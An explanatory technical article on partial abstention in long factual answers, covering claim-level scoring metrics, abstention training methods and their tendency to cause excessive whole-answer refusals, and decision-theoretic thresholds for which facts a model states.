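# Partial knowledge in long factual answers: teaching language models to abstain on some facts and not others

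## What it means for a model to know part of an answer

A large language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and it learns many facts in the process. It also writes false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, as fluently as true ones. One remedy is to train the model to abstain, usually with some form of "I don't know", when it would probably get the answer wrong. This works well for a question with a one-word answer but much less well for a biography, a list or a three-part question, because a model often knows only some of the facts involved.

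Suppose a user asks for a short biography of a lesser-known Portuguese architect. The model reliably gives her profession and country, but it gives her birth year as 1931 on some attempts and 1934 on others. It has learned nothing about her awards, though it can easily name two plausible ones. Refusing to answer would withhold two correct facts, while a confident full biography would include two invented awards and a guessed birth year. Most readers would want the correct facts without the invented awards or a guess presented as certain.

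The architect is invented, but the pattern is common. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked biographies from three commercial systems against Wikipedia and found that accuracy fell towards the end of each text. They suggest this is probably because details that tend to come first, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in training text, and because an early mistake can lead to later ones.

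### Claims, and two kinds of abstention

A claim, also called an "atomic claim" or "atomic fact", is a statement of one piece of information that someone can check on its own. "She is a Portuguese architect born in 1931" contains three. Sentences are too coarse a unit for this work. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information in the average ChatGPT sentence, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A short answer typically holds a single claim, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *LoGU*, and a long one holds many.

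A model works closed-book when it answers from what it learned in training, without documents or search. A known claim is one that the model can produce correctly and reliably closed-book, by some stated test. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, require mostly correct answers under every phrasing they try, whereas *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts knowledge as accessible if any one phrasing draws a correct answer. A model could therefore know the architect's birth year by the second test but not by the first. A request has mixed answerability when the model knows only some of the claims that a full answer needs.

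*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and treats it as a spectrum. It models refusal as a function r of the prompt and the response, where 1 means the system declines altogether, 0 means it returns its answer, and values in between mean it partially abstains. The value of r depends on how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values. The system abstains fully if any of these three quantities is 0 and answers if all are 1. For other cases, the system's designer chooses how to combine them.

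Their example of a partial case is a reply that contradicts itself, along the lines of "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), which grades each part of three-part questions separately, counts such a hedged guess as a claim. A biography instead requires the model to state some facts and withhold others. A single number such as r = 0.5 cannot record that the model should state the country and withhold the awards.

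For requests with mixed answerability, partial abstention means answering some parts and withholding or marking others, while whole-answer abstention means declining the entire request. A model that is unsure of a person's birth year can leave it out (omitting), say that it is unsure (flagging), or give a less precise answer such as "born in the early 1930s" (coarsening).

Existing evaluations often don't clearly distinguish between abstaining on part of an answer and abstaining on all of it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test built from 20 datasets, uses a broad definition of abstention that includes detailed replies that answer only certain aspects of a prompt. Its grading model then gives each reply a single yes or no. A model that writes a biography with the person's profession but abstains on their awards can therefore get the same mark as one that answers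 only "I don't know".

### Why a part may have no answer

The awards may be missing from the model's answer for quite different reasons.

The model may never have learned some of the facts, although other people know them. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, calls this "model-specific unknown knowledge". But some of what looks like ignorance in a closed-book answer is a failure of recall. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated facts a model had not stored from those it had stored but could not recall. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25–33% when they did not write out their reasoning before answering. Wikipedia is unusually well represented in training text, so the stored share is probably lower for facts about an obscure architect.

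In other systems the user or a search engine supplies documents, which may not mention the awards. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if and only if the information in it allows a plausible answer to the question. The label has only two values, and incomplete context counts as insufficient. Leading models in the paper's experiments still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient, partly because they could draw on knowledge from training. Whether they should do so depends on the application. An admissions office that wants answers only from its own rulebook will treat a correct fact from elsewhere as a fault.

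Finally, some facts may be unknown to everyone. If no record survives of what the architect was paid for her first building, neither a larger model nor a better search will help. The knowledge-boundary survey calls such cases "model-agnostic unknown". Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish questions with no agreed answer from questions whose context leaves out a needed detail.

The cause determines what a system should do next. It can look up a fact it never learned, or fetch more documents if the supplied ones have a gap, but if nobody has the fact it can only say so. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 models could tell two broader groups apart: questions with no unique answer, because of ambiguity or missing information, and questions with an answer that lay beyond the particular model. Most were better at recognising the first group. On knowledge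 questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 out of 100 at recognising the first group and 29.0 at recognising the second (both figures combine precision and recall). The architect's biography depends on the weaker skill, because the question is sound and the difficulty lies entirely in the model's own gaps.

### How to score a long answer

Comparing a full but partly invented biography with a shorter, safer one requires scoring each claim separately. The usual procedure has three steps.

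1. **Extract the claims.** A language model splits the answer into short statements. In FActScore, the method that Min and colleagues introduced, it extracts everything. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, extract only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state, and skip advice, opinion and fiction. Their extractor reads each sentence together with its neighbours, so that "she" becomes the architect's name.
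2. **Find evidence.** FActScore retrieves passages from a chosen source, Wikipedia in the original experiments. VeriScore sends each claim to Google as a query and keeps up to ten results.
3. **Verify each claim.** A model, or a human annotator, decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

A claim marked "unsupported" at the end of this process may still be true. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported and only 2.8% contradicted. The rest were inconclusive, often because part of the claim appeared in none of the results. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. A true but poorly documented award would therefore count against the biography as much as an invented one, and any training method that uses these verdicts has the same problem.

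FActScore is the share of an answer's claims that the source supports. If A is the set of claims and S the number supported, the answer scores S/|A|, with every claim weighted equally. A model's score is the average over the prompts it does not refuse. FActScore measures precision, the share of stated claims that are correct, but not recall, the share of wanted claims that the answer correctly states. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by refusing often or writing little, and they recommend also reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts. In tests of answers written from supplied data, *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) found that scoring on precision alone rewarded abstention, and that adding coverage changed which models ranked highest.

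VeriScore adds a recall term. In the notation of Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, who use it as their main measure:

- P = S/|A|
- R = min(S/K, 1)
- F1 = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. For each type of task, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims extracted from the answers of all the models they tested, which was 26 for biographies. The architect example uses K = 4 to keep the arithmetic simple.

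| Answer | Claims stated | Supported | P | R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession, country, wrong birth year, two invented awards | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Profession and country only | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Profession, country, correct birth year | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Profession, country, wrong birth year | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

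The P column gives each answer's FActScore, which excludes the refusal. Dropping the invented awards and the wrong year improves both the biography's precision and its F1. The two measures differ on whether the model should add a birth year it is unsure of to the two safe facts. Adding the year lowers expected precision. It
raises F1 by 0.19 if the year is right and lowers it by 0.10 if the year is wrong, so expected F1 rises whenever the chance of being right exceeds one in three.

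When S is below K, F1 equals 2S/(|A| + K). Adding a claim then raises the expected score if its probability of being supported exceeds S/(|A| + K), which is half the current F1. This threshold is lower when a model knows less about someone, so the score rewards less likely guesses. If the model knows nothing about the architect, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

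K is also an imperfect stand-in for completeness because any supported claim counts towards it. Two facts about the architect's schooling count as much as the two awards the user wanted. Song and colleagues concede that the measure favours longer outputs. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead collects reference facts from documents retrieved for the query and measures how many of those facts the answer covers. This is closer to ordinary recall, provided the retrieved documents contain what the user needed.

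### Three ways to train the behaviour

After pretraining a model to predict text, developers typically use supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. Researchers have used all three to teach abstention, mostly by labeling each question as a whole as answerable or unanswerable.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts with finished answers and adjust it to make each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers more probable. The model learns to imitate the answers, so a person or program must first write a biography that treats each claim the way the model should.

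Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Yang and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, measured against a copy of the model from before this stage. Each pair ranks two complete answers, so the training signal about the birth year is clearest when the answers differ only in what they say about it.

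In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a rule scores each one, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Nobody has to write a target biography, but training will reinforce whatever the rule rewards. Under the F1 above, that includes stating a birth year with a 40% chance of being right.

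## How abstention data gives each question one label

To train a model to say "I don't know" in the right places, developers need examples of questions it can't answer. These differ between models, since one may have learned the architect's birth year and another may not. Most researchers have therefore built their data from the model's own attempts at short questions, each with a single correct answer. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, set out the usual recipe:

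1. Ask the model every question in an existing dataset, once or several times.
2. Compare its attempts with the reference answer. The share that match is the question's correctness, μ.
3. Choose a threshold, τ.
4. If μ is at least τ, keep the answer as the training target. If μ is lower, replace it with "I don't know".
5. Fine-tune the same model on all the resulting examples.

Suppose the question is "When was the architect born?" and the model gives the right year in six attempts out of ten. With τ = 0.5 the target is the year, and with τ = 1 it is "I don't know". In both cases the whole question gets a single label, called a question-level label. This loses little information here because the question asks for only one fact.

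### Two early versions

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) has the model attempt each question once. In the main version, every training example keeps the correct answer and adds a question about whether the model is sure. The example ends with "I am sure" if the model's attempt was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. A variant, R-Tuning-R, is closer to the recipe above. For questions the model got wrong, it replaces the answer with one of 16 phrases such as "It is not known."

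R-Tuning-R made answers more reliable but greatly reduced the number of correct ones. On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained this way answered 44% of the test questions on subjects covered in training, and 87% of those answers were right. The same model with ordinary fine-tuning answered every question and was right 67% of the time. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 33 to 6, and correct answers fell from about 67 to 38.

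A third version, R-Tuning-U, decides which questions are uncertain without using reference answers. It samples ten answers and computes their entropy, u = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of samples that gave answer j. Ten identical answers give u = 0, and a six-to-four split between 1931 and 1934 gives u = 0.67. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure". One weakness is that a model that repeats the same wrong year ten times looks certain. Another is that half the questions count as uncertain however much the model knows. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the whole approach lets the model express only two levels of confidence.

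Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled ten answers from Llama-2-7b-chat to each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. A program marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer, a method that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on this dataset. By default, a question counted as known only if all ten answers were correct. The resulting "Idk" dataset paired each known question with one of the model's own correct answers, and every other question with a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge.

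Requiring ten correct answers out of ten is a strict test. If each attempt is independently right with probability p, the question passes with probability p¹⁰, which is about 60% for p = 0.95 and 35% for p = 0.9. About 40% of the questions that a model answers correctly 95% of the time would therefore become "I don't know" examples.

Under this rule, 55% of the test questions counted as unknown. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave wrong answers to only 6% of all test questions, but it refused to answer more than two-fifths of the questions labeled "known" (19% of all test questions). Preference training with DPO raised correct answers from 29% to 39% of all questions but lowered correct refusals from 46% to 39%. Lowering the threshold also produced more correct answers and fewer correct refusals.

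### Why the labels cause too many refusals

Zhu and colleagues trace these unnecessary refusals to two conflicts in the data. In the first, very similar questions get opposite labels. The target for "Where was she born?" may be "Lisbon" for one architect and "I don't know" for another, although the model represents the two questions almost identically. Training on the second question can lead the model to refuse the first question too.

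The second conflict arises because the labels record what the model knew before fine-tuning, which changes what it can answer. Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then retested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Correctness rose on 69% of the questions where it had been below 0.5. Not every increase crosses the threshold, but some "I don't know" labels were probably out of date before training finished. They therefore leave out "I don't know" examples whose correctness rises in this trial run, and prefer those on which the model is least certain.

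Labels made for another model do more damage. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made from Baichuan2-7B-chat's answers, the share of test questions it answered correctly fell from 29% to 9%.

Reinforcement learning avoids outdated labels because it scores the answers the model gives during training. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, TruthRL, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so answering beats abstaining only if p exceeds one half. The reward now sets the threshold, but each question still gets a single score.

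They also compared TruthRL with a simpler approach that leaves the original model unchanged and withholds its least confident answers until both systems answer the same share of questions. With the best of three confidence measures, the original model got 84.6% of the withheld questions wrong, compared with 84.3% of the questions TruthRL abstained on. TruthRL still made fewer errors, but only because training had improved its answers. This suggests that training a model to abstain may do little to improve its ability to tell which questions it can answer.

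### Degrees of knowledge

A yes-or-no label also hides large differences in how well a model knows a fact. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions into four categories by how well a version of Google's PaLM 2 knew the answers. They asked the model each question in ten prompts, each with a different set of four worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's first-choice answer (the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token) and 16 randomly sampled answers.

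| Category | First-choice answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

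The two middle categories make up 40% of the questions, and with a two-way label these have to count as either known or unknown. The share of questions that become "I don't know" examples is 76% if only HighlyKnown facts count as known, and 36% if a single correct attempt is enough.

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one category at a time, using the true answers. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the highest overall test accuracy, 43.6%, against 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts. A rule that requires ten correct answers out of ten would turn most MaybeKnown facts into refusals, even though training on their answers helped the most.

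Unknown facts had the opposite effect. As the model slowly learned them, it got worse at questions it could previously answer. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy was 43.0% if training stopped at the best point and 38.8% if it continued until the model had memorised everything. R-Tuning's main version also trains on true answers the model didn't know, but it goes through the data only once, which probably limits the harm.

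Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented this drop in accuracy. The model then answered 59% of the test questions and was right on 62% of those, and this accuracy stayed the same with longer training. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22, and correct ones from 43 to about 36.

These categories are finer than a two-way label, but each still describes one fact in one question. In the study, every question comes from a single triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, location, France). The four categories could apply to a question about the architect's birth year or her country, but not to a request for her biography, which involves more than a single triple.

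### A 2026 version

Developers still use question-level labels. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes abstention data made from short factual questions. A language model writes six question-answer pairs from each passage of public text, and a series of checks removes or rewrites faulty pairs. Another language-model review then keeps the reference answer or replaces it with an "I don't know" marker.

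This review checks whether a question's answer depends on a particular source or moment, as with the calories in a product or a current statistic with no date attached. Questions about general facts and clearly dated historical facts keep their answers, however obscure the facts are. The review doesn't test what the model being trained knows, so a question about the architect's birth year would keep its answer even if the model had never learned it.

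The next step does depend on what a model can answer. The K2 Team generated four responses to each question, using a prompt that allowed abstention. They kept the fully correct answers and the abstentions, and discarded responses that were wrong or only partly correct. If two responses give the right birth year, one gives a wrong year and one abstains, the two correct answers and the abstention remain as examples. The same question can thus have both answers and abstentions as targets, which reflects intermediate knowledge better than a fixed threshold does.

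The filter still keeps or discards each response as a whole. It also favours abstention, because it keeps abstentions even when the model could have answered. In this example, abstentions rise from a quarter of the responses to a third of the training examples. Discarding partly correct responses loses little on single-fact questions. Applied to biographies, the same rule would discard the architect's correct profession along with her wrong birth year.

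### What a model learns from these labels

A model trained on such data could simply say "I don't know" more often, whatever the question. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) explain when it learns something more useful in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*.

When a training question is familiar, the model already has associations that link it to the answer, and fine-tuning can build on them. An unfamiliar question offers few such links. The model can still reduce its training error on unfamiliar questions by learning what their answers tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call the best response of this kind an intelligent "blind guess":

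P_unf(y) = arg min over P(y) of Σ L(P(y), sᵢ), summed over all (xᵢ, sᵢ) in D_unf

D_unf is the set of unfamiliar training examples. Each has a question xᵢ and a training signal sᵢ, which is a target answer in supervised fine-tuning and a reward function in reinforcement learning. L is the training loss, and P(y) is a probability distribution over answers. The question xᵢ doesn't appear inside the loss, so the same distribution has to be used for every unfamiliar question. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that the model learns this distribution and defaults to it on later unfamiliar questions.

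In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on example i is −log P(sᵢ), where sᵢ is the target answer, and the total loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the frequencies of the targets. If answer y is the target of n_y out of N unfamiliar examples, then the model's blind guess is P_unf(y) = n_y/N. When the targets are the true birth years of unfamiliar people, this guess is a spread of plausible years, and the model will state one of them when asked about another unfamiliar person. The blind guess becomes "I don't know" if that is the target of every unfamiliar example.

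Kang and colleagues tested this on MMLU by arranging the training data so that the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, in equal numbers. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an equal split between B and C, even when the right answer was A or D. When another model was trained on unfamiliar questions with answers spread evenly across all four options, its predictions moved towards an equal split among the four.

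They then tested "I don't know" labels on TriviaQA with Llama 2 7B. They sampled 12 answers to each question before fine-tuning and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They trained three models on the same questions with different targets:

- **True answers throughout.** The model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- **"I don't know" on unfamiliar questions, true answers on the rest.** The model answered familiar questions mostly correctly and said "I don't know" more often as familiarity fell.
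- **The same number of "I don't know" targets, placed at random.** The model's pattern of answers and refusals did not change with familiarity.

The last two models were trained on the same number of refusals, so the difference must come from where the refusals were placed. If 40 of 100 training questions are unfamiliar, targeted labelling puts all 40 refusals on those questions. Random placement puts about 16 on them and 24 on the familiar ones, which is 40% of each group. Familiarity then doesn't predict whether the target is a refusal, so training doesn't teach the model to connect the two. This also helps explain why labels taken from another model worked badly for Cheng and colleagues, since those labels reflect the other model's knowledge.

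Rewards can also determine how a model responds to unfamiliar questions. In a reinforcement-learning version of the experiment, a correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, because a guess could not score lower and might score higher. But when abstaining scored 0, the model abstained on them. In that case, an answer that is right with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3, so answering beats abstaining only if p exceeds 0.6.

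### Where the recipe stops

For a short question, replacing the whole target is easy. Kang and colleagues point out that targets for long answers need to omit unfamiliar concepts while keeping familiar ones, and can be expensive to collect. For the architect, someone would have to write a biography containing her profession and country but not her awards, and a different one for a model that could name the awards correctly. Kang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning with a learned reward model.

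Even in those experiments, they gave each biography prompt a single familiarity score, the average number of incorrect facts in two sampled responses. That score measures how many mistakes a model makes about the architect, but not whether they concern her awards or her birth year. They write in their conclusion that the blind-guess account covers examples that are entirely unfamiliar, but that many real requests are partly familiar, and this "middle ground" still needs a better description.

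Gekhman and colleagues also leave long text to future work, because their method would need a new way to compare sampled answers with the truth. Compute is another obstacle. The method samples 17 answers to each of ten prompts, so it needs 170 model runs per fact and more than 15 million for their dataset. Testing every claim in a 26-claim biography this way would take 4,420 runs before anyone had written the target.

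### Tests with the same single label

Many tests of abstention have the same limitation as the training data. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues give each prompt a yes-or-no label for whether the model should abstain, and pair it with a yes-or-no verdict on the reply. They tell the grading model that the answer's accuracy and length don't matter.

Those instructions suit the benchmark's purpose, which is to test whether models notice that something is wrong with a question, but they can't be used to tell whether a model expressed doubt about the right fact. One biography might state the architect's profession confidently and say that her awards are unknown. Another might express doubt about her profession, which the model knows, and then list two invented awards. Both explicitly express uncertainty, so both could receive a "Yes".

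To check the grader, the researchers had human annotators label a sample of 300 responses as full abstention, partial abstention or no abstention. The annotators settled disagreements by discussion. The grader was 88% accurate against the human labels on held-out responses, but it cannot report a partial abstention. A developer who trained a model to leave out only the awards could not tell from the grader's output whether the training had worked.

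## What a single label costs in a biography

With a question-level label, a model learns either to write a whole biography or to refuse, though the most useful answer is often a partial biography.

Suppose the model has ten candidate facts about the Portuguese architect. It has a 95% chance of being right about each of four facts, including her profession and country, a 70% chance for each of three more, including her birth year, and a 20% chance for each of the last three, including two awards. Each correct fact in the answer adds 2 points to the score, each wrong one subtracts 3, and an omitted fact adds nothing.

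Kang and colleagues used the same points for whole answers in one experiment, so the threshold is again 0.6. A fact with probability p of being right adds 5p − 3 points on average, which is 1.75 for each of the four safest facts, 0.5 for each of the next three and −2 for each of the last three.

| Answer | Expected correct facts | Expected wrong facts | Expected points | Chance of no errors | Expected F1 |
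|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | no claims | 0 |
| Best four facts | 3.8 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 81% | 0.54 |
| Best seven facts | 5.9 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 28% | 0.69 |
| All ten facts | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.2% | 0.65 |

The chance of no errors is the product of the individual chances. This assumes that the facts are independent, so an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another. The F1 scores are calculated as if all ten facts were wanted.

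The seven-fact answer is worth 6 points more than the full biography and 8.5 more than a refusal. Each of the ten facts can be included or left out, so there are 1,024 possible answers, but a question-level label allows only two of them.

### The same biography can get either label

The architect's label depends on how a developer combines ten chances into one verdict. If an attempt counts as correct only when every fact in it is right, a single attempt passes about 0.2% of the time. The model would then almost never meet the rule that Cheng and colleagues use for trivia questions, which requires ten correct attempts out of ten, so the target would be "I don't know".

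*UAlign* (Xue, Mi and colleagues, 2024) uses a far more lenient rule for short questions. It samples ten answers and counts the question as known if at least one is correct. Otherwise, the target becomes "Sorry, I don't know." If attempts are independent, a single fact with a 20% chance of being right on each attempt passes this test 89% of the time, but a ten-fact biography that has to be entirely correct passes only about 2% of the time. The rule is therefore too lenient for the awards on their own and too strict for a biography that includes them.

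A developer could instead average over the facts. The mean chance of being correct is 0.65, so the request counts as answerable at any threshold up to that value. The target is then a full biography, including three facts that the model gets wrong four times out of five.

With the points used here, averaging picks the better of the two options. The full answer has an expected value of n(5m − 3), where n is the number of facts and m is their mean chance of being right, so it beats a refusal whenever m exceeds 0.6. But the result depends on how many facts on the list the model is likely to get wrong. If the developer adds two facts with a 20% chance each, the mean falls to 0.575 and the full biography is worth −1.5 points. The label changes to "unanswerable", although the model is just as likely as before to get the original facts about the architect right, and the seven-fact answer is still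 worth 8.5 points.

### Readers who cannot tolerate errors

A seven-fact answer scores best under this point system, but it doesn't suit every reader. It contains 1.1 wrong facts on average and is free of error only about 28% of the time. Someone who plans to print the answer on a museum label without checking it would do better with the four safest facts, which are all correct 81% of the time. A reader who wanted a 90% chance of an error-free text could use only two facts.

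One way to represent such a reader is to raise the penalty for errors. If a correct fact earns u₁ points and a wrong one costs u₂, stating a fact with probability p is worth u₁p − u₂(1 − p), which is positive when

p > u₂/(u₁ + u₂)

Luo and colleagues derive this threshold to decide which steps of a model's reasoning should be used in its final answer. With u₁ = 2, increasing the penalty from 3 to 18 raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 and shortens the best answer from seven facts to four. Refusing to answer at all is best only if the penalty for an error is more than 19 times the reward for a correct fact, which puts the threshold above 0.95.

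The penalty can also differ from fact to fact. If the penalty is 8 points for wrongly crediting the architect with a major prize and 3 for a wrong birth year, the model should include the prize only if the probability that it is correct is above 0.8, and the birth year only if that probability is above 0.6.

Small errors in the model's estimates of its own chances do limited harm. Luo and colleagues show that if an estimate is off by at most ε, using it instead of the true probability lowers the expected score by at most (u₁ + u₂)ε per decision. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right about the birth year but estimates 55%. It omits the year and loses an expected 0.5 points, within the bound of 5 × 0.15 = 0.75. An error changes the model's decision only when the true chance and the estimate lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

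Developers can also let the user choose how cautious the model should be. Cheng and colleagues built several versions of their training data, each with a different threshold for what counts as known, and put a confidence level from 0 to 1 at the start of each question. A single model trained on all the versions could then answer more or less cautiously depending on that number. Their model still answers or refuses the whole question, but a claim-level target could use the same method to control how many facts about the architect the model includes.

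### When separate decisions are optimal

Deciding on each fact separately works here because an answer's total is the sum of the points for its facts. The expected total is therefore the sum of the facts' expected values, even if the facts are not independent, so the best answer includes every fact with a positive expected value and no others.

Nguyen and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Multilabel Classification with Partial Abstention*, work out the general theory for programs that attach several labels to one item, such as the topics of a news article. Such a program normally decides yes or no for every label. They allow it to abstain on some of them and score the result as

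L = ℓ(labels it decided) + g(number of abstentions)

where ℓ measures the loss from wrong decisions and g is a penalty for abstaining. The simplest case counts 1 for each wrong label and a constant c for each abstention. The best policy is then to decide a label if its chance of being wrong is at most c, and to abstain otherwise.

In the biography example, an omission scores 2 points less than a correct fact and an error scores 5 less, so c = 2/5. The model should state a fact if its chance of being wrong is at most 0.4, which means its chance of being right is at least 0.6, the same threshold as before.

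The penalty for each omitted fact may vary, since the first missing fact may matter a great deal to the reader and the sixth hardly at all. A single fixed threshold then no longer works, but there is still a simple solution, which is to rank the facts from most to least certain, compute the expected loss of stating the top k facts for each k, and choose the k with the lowest expected loss. Nguyen and Hüllermeier prove that this is optimal whenever the loss from errors adds up over the labels, whether or not the labels are independent.

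Nguyen and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Reliable Multilabel Classification*, an earlier version of the work, tested partial abstention on six standard data sets with between 6 and 174 labels per item. When they measured errors by counting wrong labels, partial abstention often led to a much lower loss than deciding every label or abstaining on all of them. The advantage disappeared as the fixed penalty for each abstention approached 0.5, because the more likely of two options is right at least half the time. A birth year has many more than two possible values, so a model's best guess may be right only 20% of the time, and abstaining can be worthwhile even at a penalty well above 0.5.

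### When value attaches to the whole text

The calculation changes if a single error spoils the entire answer. Suppose any error, or any number of them, costs 1 point, and each omitted fact costs 0.1. A biography with a mistake in it is then as bad as no biography at all. Compared with refusing, an answer with d facts gains 0.1d minus its chance of containing an error:

- The best four facts gain 0.4 − 0.185 ≈ 0.21.
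- The best seven gain 0.7 − 0.721 ≈ −0.02.
- All ten gain 1.0 − 0.998, or almost nothing.

Including seven facts is now slightly worse than refusing, and including four is best. The threshold for including a fact also depends on the rest of the text. Let Q be the chance that the rest of the text is free of error. Adding an independent fact that has probability p of being correct improves the score by 0.1 but raises the chance of an error by Q(1 − p), so it is worth adding only if p > 1 − 0.1/Q. For the first fact, Q is 1 and the threshold is 0.9. After seven facts, the threshold is 0.64. After eight, it is below zero, so even a wild guess is worth including, because the text almost certainly contains an error already.

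Facts therefore can't be judged one at a time under this goal. Nguyen and Hüllermeier show that when labels are independent, ranking them by certainty and comparing answers of every possible length still finds the best answer. Without independence, the labels' individual probabilities aren't enough to identify the best answer.

Suppose the three facts with a 70% chance all depend on whether the model has confused the architect with a namesake, so that they are either all right or all wrong. Each still has a 70% chance of being right, and the seven-fact answer is still worth 8.5 points under the original scoring. But the chance that this answer is free of error rises from 28% to 57%. Under the all-or-nothing scoring it now gains 0.27, more than the 0.21 for four facts, so the best answer has changed even though each fact is as certain as before. If the facts can depend on each other in any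 way, the same individual chances allow the probability of an error-free answer to be anywhere from 0 to 70%.

Nguyen and Hüllermeier give a small example in which the two goals call for opposite answers. Three labels are all "no" with probability 1/4. The other four possibilities are three "yes" labels, or two "yes" and one "no" in any of the three arrangements, and each has probability 3/16. Each label is therefore "yes" with probability 9/16, so answering "yes" three times gives the fewest expected errors. But the most likely combination is three "no" labels, so that is the best answer if only a fully correct one counts.

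Independence is a doubtful assumption for biographies because, as Min and colleagues suggest, an early mistake can lead to later ones. The 28% figure is therefore only a rough guide. The additive calculation also has a weakness, because the value of one fact can depend on another. For example, the year the architect won an award is of little use if the answer leaves out which award it was.

Most readers probably fall between the two extremes. They would accept an occasional mistake but stop trusting the text after several. Even for a reader who rejects any text with an error, the best answer in this example contains four facts, and neither question-level label would allow that answer.

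### Models trained to refuse whole answers

Luo and colleagues compared models trained to abstain with the same models before that training, on five sets of questions that call for long factual answers. They used the abstaining models as a baseline for their own method, which trains a model to keep only its more reliable content. The table shows the average F1 over all five sets and more detailed results on 183 biography requests. All figures are out of 100.

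| Model | Average F1: before → after | Biography F1 | Biography precision | Biography recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 → 37.9 | 35.3 → 23.4 | 26.3 → 18.4 | 61.6 → 34.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 → 30.2 | 39.9 → 21.9 | 30.7 → 18.7 | 65.2 → 29.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 → 44.2 | 43.5 → 32.2 | 35.8 → 25.9 | 64.4 → 44.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 → 7.9 | 37.6 → 4.7 | 32.0 → 4.2 | 51.5 → 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 → 24.2 | 48.2 → 33.9 | 41.4 → 33.1 | 60.7 → 38.0 |

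F1 fell for every model on every set. Qwen3-8B lost more than half its average score and almost half its score on biographies.

It's less clear what these models learned from. Luo and colleagues cite UAlign and the R-Tuning method of Zhang and colleagues for the baseline, but they don't describe how they decided that a model could not answer a long question. The main version of R-Tuning teaches a model to add a statement of confidence to its answer instead of refusing, but other researchers use the name for a version that teaches refusal. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), for instance, describes R-Tuning as finding the questions a model answers wrongly and training it to refuse them. Luo and colleagues blame the low scores on "directly refusing to answer", which suggests that they used a version that teaches refusal.

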